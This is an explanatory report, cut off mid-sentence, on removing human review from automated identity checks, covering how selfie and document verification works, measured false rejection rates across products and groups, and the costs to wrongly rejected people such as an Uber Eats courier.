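# Removing human review from automated identity decisions: error costs, recourse and safeguards for wrongly rejected users

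## How does an automated identity check reach a decision, and where do people come in?

In an automated identity check, software wholly or mostly decides whether someone applying for an account or a public service is the person they claim to be. The applicant usually photographs a passport or driving licence with a phone and then takes a selfie. The software examines the document, checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Banks, online platforms and government agencies use such checks. Confirming an applicant's identity before the account opens is called identity proofing, whether software or a clerk does it.

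Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and similar firms to identify and verify their customers, a process known as a know-your-customer (KYC) check. According to The Strategist's *Entity resolution*, an article on matching records about people, the rules make banks gather information on individuals to investigate them and avoid helping criminals. In the United States, the requirement takes the form of a Customer Identification Program.

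Firms have handed much of this work to software because it is fast and cheap, and can handle a sudden rush of applications without a queue forming. Entrust's *Document Report Instant*, a fully automated document check from the vendor formerly called Onfido, returns 95% of its results in under five seconds. Didit's *False Positives vs. Negatives in Fraud Detection*, a guide from another vendor, gives a list price of $0.33 for a full identity check, which would pay a reviewer on $20 an hour for about one minute. Entrust also argues that automation protects privacy, because without manual review no employee looks at the customer's passport.

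### One applicant, step by step

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the process into resolution, validation and verification. Resolution identifies which person, among everyone the service covers, the applicant claims to be. Validation confirms that the documents and details are genuine and accurate. Verification confirms that they belong to the person holding the phone. Someone using a stolen passport can pass the first two steps but should fail verification.

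Imagine a woman opening a bank account from her kitchen. Her driving licence is eight years old, and she moved house last month.

Resolution begins when she types in her name, date of birth and address and photographs both sides of the licence. Temoshok and colleagues require the app to capture the document live, so that the bank has some assurance that the photos show a physical card and not a doctored file. Software reads the printed text, including the licence number. Together, these details should distinguish her from everyone else with her name.

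Validation has two parts. In the first, the software authenticates the document. It compares the layout, fonts and security features with a template for that type of licence, and looks for signs that the image was digitally edited or photographed from a screen. It also checks that the printed text matches the barcode or, on a passport, the machine-readable zone (the lines of coded characters on the photo page). If a passport has a chip that the phone can read, Entrust's *Document report*, the vendor's standard document check, skips the visual tests because the issuing authority has cryptographically signed the chip's data. Kimery (2026), in *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*, reported that banks in the United States may also verify customers with state-issued mobile driver's licences, which are stored on the phone.

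In the second half of validation, the software compares her details with outside records, such as those of the state motor vehicle department or a regulated data company. Her house move may count against her here, because the record may still hold her old address even though her licence is genuine and she has told the truth. The NIST guidelines also require a search of death records, to catch people using the identity of someone who has died.

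Verification starts with a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is recording a live person rather than a photo, mask or inserted video. Vendors do this in different ways. In one version described in Entrust's *Facial Similarity reports*, the applicant turns her head; in another, she reads three random digits aloud while filming herself. The software then scores how likely the recording is to be real. It also checks separately for a fake webcam or phone emulator, because fraudsters can feed generated video straight into the data stream, bypassing the camera.

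The next step is the face comparison. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says its software finds the face in each image, crops it and turns it upright, then converts it into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents the face. The software then compares the two vectors and returns a similarity score. Matching her selfie to her own licence is a one-to-one comparison. Some firms add a one-to-many search, which compares her face with a whole database. Entrust, for example, sells a report that looks for the applicant among the faces a client has already processed, to find people who apply repeatedly under different names. Twins can cause false matches in such a search, and Temoshok and colleagues require a person to confirm a match before a provider turns anyone down because of it.

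The bank may also collect fraud signals: whether her phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card, how long her email account has existed, whether her address is a virtual post-office box, and whether the same device has submitted many other applications. These signals are circumstantial and don't concern her face or her licence. A person with a new phone and a new address may trigger several at once without having done anything odd.

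### Scores and thresholds

The World Bank explains in a primer on identity systems that biometric matching, unlike a password check, is probabilistic because two captures of the same person always differ a little. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold, the similarity score above which the software accepts the applicant and below which it rejects them or refers the case to a person.

Many products use two thresholds. By default, GBG, an identity-data company, passes face scores of 80 or higher, sends scores between 70 and 80 to a human reviewer, and fails lower scores. It also sells a variant with a single threshold of 50 and no range for human review. Whether a person reviews a borderline face can therefore depend on which module a bank bought and how it set the thresholds. Scores are not comparable between vendors. A sample result in Entrust's documentation shows a pass with a face score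 of 0.65, on a scale that ends at 1.

When genuine people score low, the reasons are mostly ordinary. Didit's *Help Center* lists old document photos, small or low-contrast printed portraits, worn cards, glasses, a new beard, dim rooms and cheap front cameras. It warns that a threshold tuned on fresh passports "will decline real people" where customers carry older documents, so the woman with the eight-year-old licence has some reason to worry.

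Whatever the setting, the software can make two kinds of error. It can refuse or fail to verify a genuine person (a false rejection), or it can pass an impostor or a forged document (a false acceptance). Engineers use two narrower measures for the face comparison alone. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the software scores as different people, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it scores as the same person. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so reducing both requires better software, images or evidence.

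Temoshok and colleagues allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people and one false non-match in 100 comparisons of the same person. They also require one fixed threshold for everyone, since adjusting it for each demographic group is not feasible. The stricter limit on false matches presumably reflects a judgement that letting an impostor in is much worse than turning a customer away. That judgement is easier to defend when the rejected customer has another option.

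### Combining the results

A face match is only one part of an automated identity decision. Renwick (2026), in *A biometric match is evidence, not the whole identity decision*, argues that validating the document and linking the applicant to the right record need their own evidence and decisions. The software has to combine all of these into a single decision to accept, reject or refer the applicant.

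Automated identity systems commonly require a user to pass every check. Under Didit's status definitions, a session is approved only if every check passes and declined if any check fails. A low score, mismatched data or a possible match on an anti-money-laundering list sends the case to a person. Entrust likewise marks a document "clear" only if all the underlying tests pass.

When applicants must pass every test, each extra test gives a genuine applicant one more chance to fail. The NIST guidelines allow document software to reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and face software to miss up to 1% of genuine matches. If a product were at both limits, the failures were independent, and nobody got a second try, 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of genuine applicants would pass both tests and about 11% would not. The liveness check and address lookup could then reject more. Real products may do far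 better than these limits. Even so, a vendor's figure for face matching alone reveals little about the end-to-end false rejection rate, the share of genuine applicants who fail the process at any step.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Such figures are easy to misread when compared, because biometric researchers and fraud teams use "false positive" for opposite errors. Biometric researchers test for a match, so a false positive is an impostor who was accepted. NIST uses the terms this way, equating a false positive with a false match and a false negative with a false non-match. Fraud teams test for fraud, so their false positive is an honest customer who was flagged.

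Two glossary entries from the identity vendor Persona, *False negative* and *False positive*, give both senses and assign the biometric one to identity verification. Not every vendor follows this convention. Mitek's *False negative* applies the term to an approved application that used a stolen identity or forged documents. A brochure advertising fewer false positives may therefore mean that the product keeps out more criminals or that it turns away fewer customers. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this ambiguity.

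### Four ways to involve a person

Human review means a person with the authority to change the result examines an individual case, either before or after the decision. Firms arrange this in four basic ways.

1. A person reviews every case. Entrust lets clients send all documents to its manual team. Some sessions at Veriff's *Meanings of various verification statuses and decisions*, a help page from another vendor, have finished the automated checks and wait for a specialist's decision.
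2. A person reviews only the cases that the software refers. Highnote's *Identity Verification*, a card-issuing company's documentation, describes this flow: automated checks run first, and an agent picks up applications that look fraudulent or seem to contain wrong information.
3. A person looks only when somebody challenges a rejection. The tools exist for this. Ping Identity's *Reviewing and managing verification* explains how a client's staff can approve a user by hand, for instance after a borderline photo match.
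4. Nobody looks. The software's answer stands.

Some firms fall between these. According to Orum's *Person Statuses*, a failed identification at the payment company automatically starts a manual review and a retry, so a wrongly rejected customer has the decision reviewed without having to ask. An appeals desk helps only people who find it and persist.

"Removing human review" can describe a move between any two of the four arrangements, and the effects differ widely. A bank that goes from reviewing everyone to reviewing only referred cases still has a person check the doubtful ones. A bank that stops reviewing referred cases has to accept or reject those in its middle band automatically. If it rejects them, people who used to wait a day for an answer are refused within seconds and must complain to reach a person. Closing the appeals desk may change nothing for most applicants, but it may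 leave the few whom the software wrongly rejects with no way to appeal.

The vendor and the bank can also each believe that the other is reviewing cases. Entrust sells a face check called Photo, which is backed by its own analysts, and a faster one called Photo Fully Auto, which is not. It intends the faster version for clients who review cases themselves, and warns that this version could leave more users "incorrectly rejected". A bank that buys it and hires no reviewers has moved to the fourth arrangement, perhaps without anyone there deciding to.

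Switching from a human-backed document check to an automated one can change which tests are run as well as who reviews the results. Entrust's *Document Report Instant migration guide* lists several tests from the older, human-backed check as "currently not supported" in the automated one. These include comparing the name on the document with the name the applicant supplied, and checking whether the document has been reported lost or stolen to the police. If rejections rise or fall after such a switch, the removal of human reviewers may not be the cause.

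NIST's distinction between attended and unattended proofing concerns whether an agent takes part in the session, not whether a person makes the decision. Temoshok and colleagues combine it with location to get four types: remote attended (a video call), remote unattended (the phone app), on-site attended (a branch counter, or a kiosk with an agent on screen) and on-site unattended (a kiosk alone). They define the unattended types as fully automated. Yet their approved methods, even for remote unattended proofing, include having a proofing agent compare stored images later. A proofing agent is a trained employee who makes limited decisions about evidence and faces. The applicant in her kitchen might therefore never speak to anyone and still have a person decide her case later. For applicants whom the normal process cannot handle, the guidelines add a trusted referee, an agent with extra training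 and more discretion.

### Three kinds of "no"

A rejection can mean that the software could not capture the information it needed, for example because glare covered the licence number. It can also mean that the software captured everything but could not verify it, perhaps because the address disagreed with the motor vehicle record, or that it found signs of fraud, such as fonts that no genuine licence uses. These cases call for different responses, and Entrust's document results separate them roughly as follows.

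| Kind of "no" | Example | Entrust's label | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not capture | Key details cropped or hidden | Rejected | Ask for another image of the same document |
| Could not verify | Document has expired | Caution | Ignore, refer to a manual team, or ask for another document |
| Suspected fraud | Fonts do not match the genuine document | Suspected | Block, or refer to a manual team |

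The fit is imperfect because Entrust also files applicants below the minimum age under "rejected", and by default it labels a photo of a printout "suspected", although a customer may have photographed a photocopy innocently. Yoti, another vendor, uses "reject" for a possible forgery and "not available" for a check it could not do, usually because of poor images or user error. Similarly, a score of 0 in GBG's standard face module means that the comparison produced no result, and the company tells clients not to read it as a mismatch.

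Other systems combine the three. Veriff uses the single status "declined" for reasons that include a poor reference photo, an official registry that did not respond, a system processing failure, an expired document, a face that does not match and known fraud. Each reason has its own code, but clients may not receive every code, and a bank that acts on the status alone will treat a user affected by a registry outage like a known fraudster. Under Veriff's rules, a user who goes through ten resubmission attempts is also declined, with the code "Suspicious behaviour", even if the only problem was a bad camera.

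Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because some evidence is ambiguous. An impostor and the rightful owner of an old licence can get the same low face score. Entrust therefore suggests that clients choose between blocking such a user and asking them to try again, perhaps with a more recent document.

That choice determines what the applicant can do next. *Applicant statuses*, from another vendor, Sumsub, distinguishes a temporary rejection, after which the applicant may repeat the failed steps, from a final one, after which she may not. The digital-asset company Crossmint tells its business customers that a rejection without stated reasons was usually based on a risk assessment and allows no retry. An honest applicant whom the software flags as a risk at Crossmint will therefore probably get no explanation and no second attempt.

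## How often are genuine people rejected, and who are they?

Most published error rates for identity checks cover only the face comparison, and they are low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives about one error in 1,000 for cooperative uses such as banking apps and passport checks, depending on conditions. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) measured the whole process. Of the five commercial products it tested, the best rejected about one genuine person in ten and the worst rejected more than half.

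These figures are compatible because the face comparison is only one of the steps at which an applicant can be rejected. It also can't start until the software has two usable pictures of a face.

### The face matcher on its own

NIST continually tests face-matching algorithms from developers on stored photographs. The March 2026 edition covered more than 350 algorithms. According to the trade-press article *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* in Biometric Update, Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08%. At that setting, one impostor comparison in a million would pass, which is 100 times stricter than the one in 10,000 that NIST's identity-proofing guidelines require.

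Matching a selfie to a photographed licence is harder, and the US Department of Homeland Security tested that task in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The test involved 1,632 volunteers, three phone models and 16 vendors, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met all the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The vendor Shufti reported that its own false non-match rate was below 0.68%, while three vendors had rates above 50%.

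Some systems failed before comparing anything because they could not find and crop the portrait on the card. In the department's previous round of tests, such failures accounted for 55% of the errors in this step, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Good matchers are easy to find, but a buyer who assumes that every product has one could turn away half of its customers.

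### The General Services Administration study

Fatima and colleagues worked with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's Login.gov sign-in service. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the agency recruited participants from across the United States and its territories, and 3,991 of them completed every check. Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of the five products, in random order.

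The researchers hid the vendors' branding where they could and didn't tell participants whether they had passed. They reviewed each transaction by hand to exclude fraudulent ones. They counted any rejection of a genuine person as an error, whichever step caused it, so their figures are end-to-end false rejection rates. The products appear under animal code names.

| Product | False rejection rate | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
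|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants, and participants with the darkest skin tones (both rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

Three of the five products used face matchers that NIST had tested in its own evaluation, yet no product got below 10%.

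The last two columns come from a test of whether rejection rates differed between demographic groups by more than luck would explain. Fatima and colleagues compared 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone, which participants rated themselves on a ten-shade scale. With that many comparisons, something will often look unusual by accident. Thirteen independent tests at the usual 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about half the time (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%). The researchers therefore used a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by drawing new samples from the existing data. For each product it worked like this:

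1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the participants at random, allowing repeats, and keep each person's group memberships and results together.
2. Calculate every group's rejection rate in the new sample, and note the largest gap between any group's new rate and its original one.
3. Do this 1,000 times. The margin is the gap that only 2.5% of the samples exceed.
4. Flag any group whose original rate differs from the product's overall rate by more than the margin.

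With the margin applied, the upper bound for Dingo's rejection rate was 21.3%. The rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin tones both exceeded it. Wombat rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely, at a rate below its lower bound of 9.7%.

Fatima and colleagues call a product "equitable" if no group falls outside the margin, but that is a weaker finding than the word suggests. Marmot's margin allows a group's rate to be anywhere from 6% to 15%, so a group that Marmot rejected 40% more often than average would still have passed. The margin's width depends mainly on the size of the smaller groups, and the band with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people. That band also came close to the upper bound on Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. None of those three results would mean much alone, but together with Dingo's they suggest that darker-skinned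 participants did worse than average on four of the five products. A larger study might well have confirmed this.

The overall rates may be too low because the researchers left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five products, and they suspect these people were less comfortable with the technology. But the rates may also overstate how often real applicants would be rejected, because participants didn't know when they had failed and so couldn't move to a brighter room and try again. It seems fairest to treat the figures as first-attempt rates.

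The researchers also did not separate rejections by cause, which could be a blurred card, an expired licence, a failed liveness check or a wrong face comparison. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since a bank can reasonably refuse an expired licence even from its owner. The researchers included known fraudulent attempts so that vendors could not tune their products to accept everyone, but they did not report how the products handled them. Marmot may therefore have rejected fewer genuine people because it was more accurate or because it was more lenient.

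In Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*, Jay Meier of FaceTec, a biometrics company, objected that the GSA is not a testing authority and that it had picked firms that assemble identity checks over firms that make the biometrics. The second objection matters for learning how good the best face technology can be, but it matters less for an applicant, who has to get through whatever assembled product the bank or agency bought. Still, the five products are not a random sample of the market. The GSA had bought 11 products and chose these vendors based on timing and technical compatibility.

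Fatima and colleagues do not consider a 10% error rate damning in itself. They point out that the alternatives can be less convenient, such as enrolling in person, or more open to fraud, such as asking only for a name, birth date and social security number. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), the GSA called the results preliminary and expected a final report in 2025 with an analysis of every step.

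### Which steps turn people away

The Homeland Security tests supply some of the missing detail because they test each step separately. Document checks performed worst. In the 2025 rally, seven products examined genuine identity cards from Maryland and California along with fraudulent ones. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports false rejection rates from 0.6% to more than 97%, and four of the seven products rejected too many genuine cards to meet the department's threshold. The product with the 0.6% rate accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent documents. Strictness didn't guarantee security either, since the product that rejected nearly every genuine card still accepted more than 10% of the fraudulent ones.

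The test was narrow because it used cards from only two states. The department's earlier round tested 12 products on cards from several states, and Biometric Update reports that accuracy depended on which phone took the picture and on the issuing state, which applicants can't do much about.

How often liveness checks reject genuine people depends heavily on the type of check. Active checks ask the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive checks analyse an ordinary image or video. In the earlier round of 660 people, the median active product accepted 85% of genuine users and the worst accepted 41%. The median passive product accepted all of them, although the worst accepted only 62%. In 2025, two of six active products and eight of 12 passive ones met the limit for rejecting genuine people, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness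 detection effectiveness highly variable*. But only one of the 12 passive products stopped enough attacks to meet the security threshold, so several of those that rarely rejected genuine users were probably just easy to fool.

A product that performs well in the laboratory can perform poorly in people's homes. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detection products on images of 634 paid volunteers. Homeland Security funded the work. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine people. The researchers photographed volunteers in office lighting and in near darkness, with a staff member guiding them, and also had volunteers take selfies following on-screen instructions. They counted a product's failure to respond as a rejection.

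The researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical product would reject 1.4% of genuine people in office light, 2.8% when people take their own selfies and 5.4% in low light. Averages across the products were higher, at 4%, 8% and 14%, because a few products did very badly. The researchers also judged each product by its worst result on any of the three phones, and seven of the nine stayed under a 3% limit in office light, four with self-taken selfies and one in low light.

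One product rejected nobody in office light on any phone. In low light, it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Testing only in good light would not reveal that some customers could have serious trouble with the product in low light, depending on their phone.

### NIST's limits, and how the steps add up

The limits on face matching and document checks mentioned earlier come from a longer list in the guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues. No limit on that list covers the whole process.

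| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Genuine face comparisons missed (false non-match rate) | 1 in 100 |
| Impostor face comparisons passed (false match rate) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Genuine documents rejected | 10% |
| Fraudulent documents accepted | 10% |
| Impersonation attempts that pass the liveness check | Under 7% |
| Genuine people who fail the liveness check | No limit in the biometric requirements |
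| Biometric performance for any demographic group | No more than 25% worse than the overall rate |

The document limit allows more failures than it appears to, because it excludes genuine cards that the software could not process. The people holding those cards cannot complete the check either.

The 25% rule is relative. In the guidelines' example, if the face software misses 0.6% of genuine matches overall, it may miss at most 0.75% for any one group. The groups to consider include those defined by sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance. This standard is strict but hard to check with a study of ordinary size. Among 1,000 members of a group, a rate of 0.75% would produce seven or eight failures and a rate of 0.6% would produce six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

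The 25% rule also applies only to biometrics. It wouldn't cover a document check that rejects 10% of genuine licences overall but 20% of those from one state, even though that 10-point gap is more than 60 times the 0.15 points that the guidelines' example allows for faces. A product could meet the rule and still have an end-to-end rejection rate that differs sharply between groups.

Because the guidelines do not limit how many genuine people a liveness check may reject, an estimate for the whole process has to assume a figure. Three percent seems reasonable, since it is the benchmark that Howard and colleagues used and close to their model's prediction for self-taken selfies. With the document and face steps at NIST's limits and the failures independent, 89.1% of genuine applicants pass both, as worked out earlier. Adding the liveness check leaves

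0.891 × 0.97 ≈ 0.864,

so the process rejects about 13.6% of them on a first attempt. The document check accounts for 100 of the 136 rejections among every 1,000 genuine applicants, and even a perfect face matcher would only bring the total down to 12.7%.

The failures may not be independent, because the same dim lighting can spoil both the licence photo and the selfie. This has little effect on the total failure rate for a first attempt, which is 10% if everyone who fails one of the smaller steps also fails the document check, and 14% if no one fails more than one step.

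Better components can greatly reduce the total false rejection rate. The best rates from the 2025 rally include 0.6% for documents and less than 0.5% for one passive liveness product. Together with Shufti's figure for face matching, they would give a total of about 1.8%. That combination can't be assumed to be safe, though, because the document product accepted more fraudulent cards than NIST allows. The gap between 1.8% and the GSA study's 10.5% also reflects the difference between testing in a facility and testing in people's homes.

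### Why trying again helps some people and not others

Vendors can reasonably argue that first-attempt failure rates exaggerate the problem, since most products let people try again. How much retries help depends on who is failing.

Suppose that 10% of genuine applicants fail on the first attempt. If they fail by chance, such as from a blurred photo or a reflection, each new attempt also fails 10% of the time, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants fail three times in a row. Suppose instead that 6% of applicants fail every time because of something that another attempt can't change. The other 94% fail at random about 4.3% of the time, so the first-attempt failure rate is still about 10%.

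| Attempts made | Still rejected if all failures are random | Still rejected if 6% always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.0% |

After three attempts, 100 of 100,000 genuine applicants are still locked out in the random case and about 6,000 in the other. A firm can't tell which case it is in from first-attempt results alone. It would have to follow individual applicants and count how many never get through.

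The 6% is only an illustration, and none of the tests above measured the real figure. The GSA study's data could help estimate it, because each participant tried all five products and the data would show whether the same people kept failing, but Fatima and colleagues published rates for each product separately. The Homeland Security results suggest that at least some people would fail repeatedly, since a person's phone and the state that issued her licence stay the same between attempts.

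People who always fail also run into limits on retries. As described earlier, Veriff declines applicants for "suspicious behaviour" after ten resubmission attempts, and honest applicants who can't pass are among those most likely to reach that limit. Most people can get past an occasional blurred photo by retrying, but people who always fail need a different route or a person who can overrule the software.

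### People with darker skin and older people

Dingo rejected darker-skinned participants at a higher rate, but the GSA study can't show which step caused this. The camera is one plausible cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the institute's findings on group differences, explains that missed matches depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and too much light can over-expose fair skin. A badly placed camera can also capture very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. False match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are good, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group.

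If lighting is the cause, a better camera or clearer instructions could help as much as a new algorithm. Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors including cultural norms* covers a 2025 review which found that many studies report better recognition of lighter-skinned people, but found no consensus that skin tone itself is the main reason. Because the problem varies by product (Marmot showed no detectable difference), a bank could ask vendors for results by group before it buys.

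In the earlier round of Homeland Security tests, active liveness checks failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over, as Biometric Update reported. Fatima and colleagues found no age group outside the margin on any of their five products. Older users may have more difficulty with on-screen instructions and timed movements, so the gap would mostly affect products that require these. Neither set of results tests that explanation.

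### People with facial differences and disabled people

Demographic studies mostly overlook people whose faces differ from the norm because of scarring, paralysis, a birthmark, surgery or a condition present from birth. The best available evidence on this group is a small 2024 survey by the campaign organisation Face Equality International, *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*. It drew 60 usable responses from adults in eight countries, mostly the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the respondents, 77% said their condition made their face look asymmetric and 58% said it affected how their face moved.

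Among respondents who had tried face recognition in a banking app or a similar secure app, 14% said it never worked for them, 4% said it worked occasionally, 29% sometimes and 21% every time. Passport e-gates never worked for 12% and always worked for 27%. One respondent tried to open a bank account with an app that "would not approve that I was human". Another could use banking apps that relied on the phone's own face unlock, but could not complete one bank's separate face registration and so could not make transfers.

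These percentages come from 60 respondents, so 14% is at most eight people. Face Equality International recruited through social media and its member groups, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and it had no comparison group without facial differences. The banking question also combined everyday logins with checks on new customers. The organisation does not claim that the results are representative, but they do show that some real people experience repeated failures. It cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide have a facial difference, so even a modest failure rate would affect many people.

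In the survey, people with skin conditions seemed to report more trouble across many uses, as did people whose conditions change how the face moves. Both patterns are tentative and worth testing properly. Active liveness checks could explain the second, because someone with facial paralysis may be unable to blink or smile on command. Respondents who rated their difference as barely noticeable sometimes had problems too, so a bank could not reliably identify in advance which customers would need help.

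*Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) points out that many of these failures happen before any face comparison. One survey respondent with a small, receding jaw could not set up face unlock on a new phone because it kept asking for a raised chin. In India, acid-attack survivors who could not blink for a bank's camera took their case to the Supreme Court. A more accurate matcher would not have helped any of them. Che also notes that the vendor iProov has a certificate for its liveness check showing a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14%, but that the certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. The overall rate could stay low even if the product rejected every such person, as long as the test included few of them.

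The evidence on blind people is thinner still. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, argues that a system remains inaccessible if users cannot provide a usable image or recover on their own after a failure. For example, an instruction to centre the face in an on-screen outline is useless to someone who can't see the outline, unless the app also gives spoken directions. But Fatima and colleagues did not break down their results by disability, so these tests don't show how much more often blind applicants fail than others.

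### People whose documents or records don't fit

Some genuine people are rejected because of problems with their documents that retaking a photo cannot fix. A woman who changed her surname after getting her passport may hold a genuine document that doesn't match her bank application or an outside record. Others have an expired licence, or a document with an old portrait of a face that has since changed. One respondent to the Face Equality International survey tried to travel only while their passport was fairly new, because they feared the machines would stop recognising their face as it deteriorated.

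None of these tests gives a separate rejection rate for people with changed names or old documents. People with no acceptable document are missing from the figures altogether. Every participant in the GSA study needed an identity card and a phone to photograph it with, so people without these could not take part or be counted as false rejections. A firm's own statistics also omit them if it counts only completed applications, because a person who sees that she has none of the accepted documents and closes the app is not recorded as a rejection.

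## What does a wrong rejection cost the person?

A wrongly rejected person can lose anything from a few minutes to months of income. The loss depends mainly on what the account gives access to and how long the firm or agency takes to correct the mistake. Officials and economists have counted the harm in two very large public programmes, one in California and one in the Indian state of Jharkhand. For banks and work platforms, the evidence is mostly lawsuits and press reports, which can show that a kind of loss happens but not how often.

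### Refusal at the door and lockout

When a bank refuses a new applicant, she still has her money and can try another bank. That is little help if she would fail the check everywhere. The acid-attack survivors in India would have met the same obstacle at any other bank with a blink test. Che reports that the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to such tests in 2025. Refusal also does more harm where there is only one provider, as with unemployment benefits, because the person has nowhere else to apply.

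Being locked out of an existing account is usually worse than being refused a new one, because the person has come to rely on the account. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a couple in Oxfordshire who were about to complete a house purchase. The digital bank Revolut suspended the wife's account for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review", with the £37,000 deposit in it. If Revolut had rejected her when she first applied, the couple could have kept the deposit somewhere else.

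A lockout can also last much longer. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it and almost ruined the business. Eighteen months later he was suing to get the money back, according to *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026). The two cases illustrate the harm a lockout can do, but neither report shows that an identity check had failed, and banks freeze accounts for many other reasons, including suspected money laundering.

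Someone who loses one of three bank accounts for a week is better off than someone who can't open a first account to receive wages. But a firm has less excuse for wrongly locking out an existing customer, because it has months or years of her activity to check against.

### Couriers and drivers who failed a selfie check

Uber asks its drivers and couriers to take selfies, which it compares with their profile photos to stop people lending out their accounts. Workers who are locked out of the app lose their income from Uber. In 2021, 14 workers in the UK told Wired that they had lost their contracts because of these checks, according to Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing*. Some said they could no longer pay their rent. After one worker shaved off his beard for a job interview, Uber gave him 24 hours to identify the person it believed was standing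 in for him.

The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain put the number affected at "hundreds" and alleged that the software was five times more likely to make darker-skinned workers lose their jobs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). The union was taking legal action against Uber at the time, and these are allegations rather than measurements. One driver, Abiodun Ogunyemi, took Uber to an employment tribunal in October 2021, according to the technology news site UKTN (2022).

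The best-documented case is Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it was permanently suspending him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, Uber wrote again to say he had failed a face check. Manjang denied sharing the account, called the algorithm racist and asked for a human to look at his photos. The next morning Uber upheld its decision, citing continued mismatches.

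Once Manjang sued, Uber gave a different explanation, which the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out in detail. According to Uber, its process at the time worked like this:

1. The courier takes a selfie and chooses whether software or people will compare it with the profile photo.
2. If the courier chooses people, the check fails when at least two of three specialists see a mismatch. If the courier chooses software and the software finds a mismatch, the photo goes to three human reviewers.
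3. After a first failure, Uber asks the courier to register any substitute who was using the account.
4. A further failure, at any later date, leads to deactivation unless the courier appeals successfully.

Uber's records showed 43 checks on Manjang between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 and passed them all, and he passed six of the seven for which he chose human review. The one failure was a dark selfie from December 2020, which Uber later decided probably showed him. Uber said it had suspended him in April because the times and locations of four login attempts suggested that more than one person was using the account. If that is right, the software never rejected his face, human reviewers wrongly rejected one photo, and an automated flag on his logins later triggered the suspension.

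Manjang disputed this account and argued that the records left out some of his photos. In 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because Uber had produced no documents about the unusual logins, and largely confirmed that decision a year later. It is also unclear what happened to Manjang's complaint. Uber admitted sending it to a support team that had no access to the face-check records, when it should have gone to an independent review team. According to his barrister's argument in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), Uber had been "unable to establish what review (if any) took place" at that stage.

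Uber restored Manjang's access on 16 September 2021, after 139 days, but did not tell him. The parties settled in March 2024, eight months before a scheduled 17-day final hearing, so no tribunal decided what had gone wrong or whether it was discriminatory. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund the claim. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* attributes the lockout to a failed recognition check and a subsequent automated process, but Uber told the BBC that its check "includes robust human review", as BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports. Manjang said he could not have challenged the company without the regulator, his union and his lawyers, a combination of support that most couriers would not have.

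The technical step here is the same one-to-one comparison that a bank makes when it opens an account, but a bank may make it only once. Suppose that each comparison wrongly fails a genuine person 1% of the time, which is NIST's limit, and that the failures are independent. Over 43 checks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. If a second failure closes the account, the chance of losing it is

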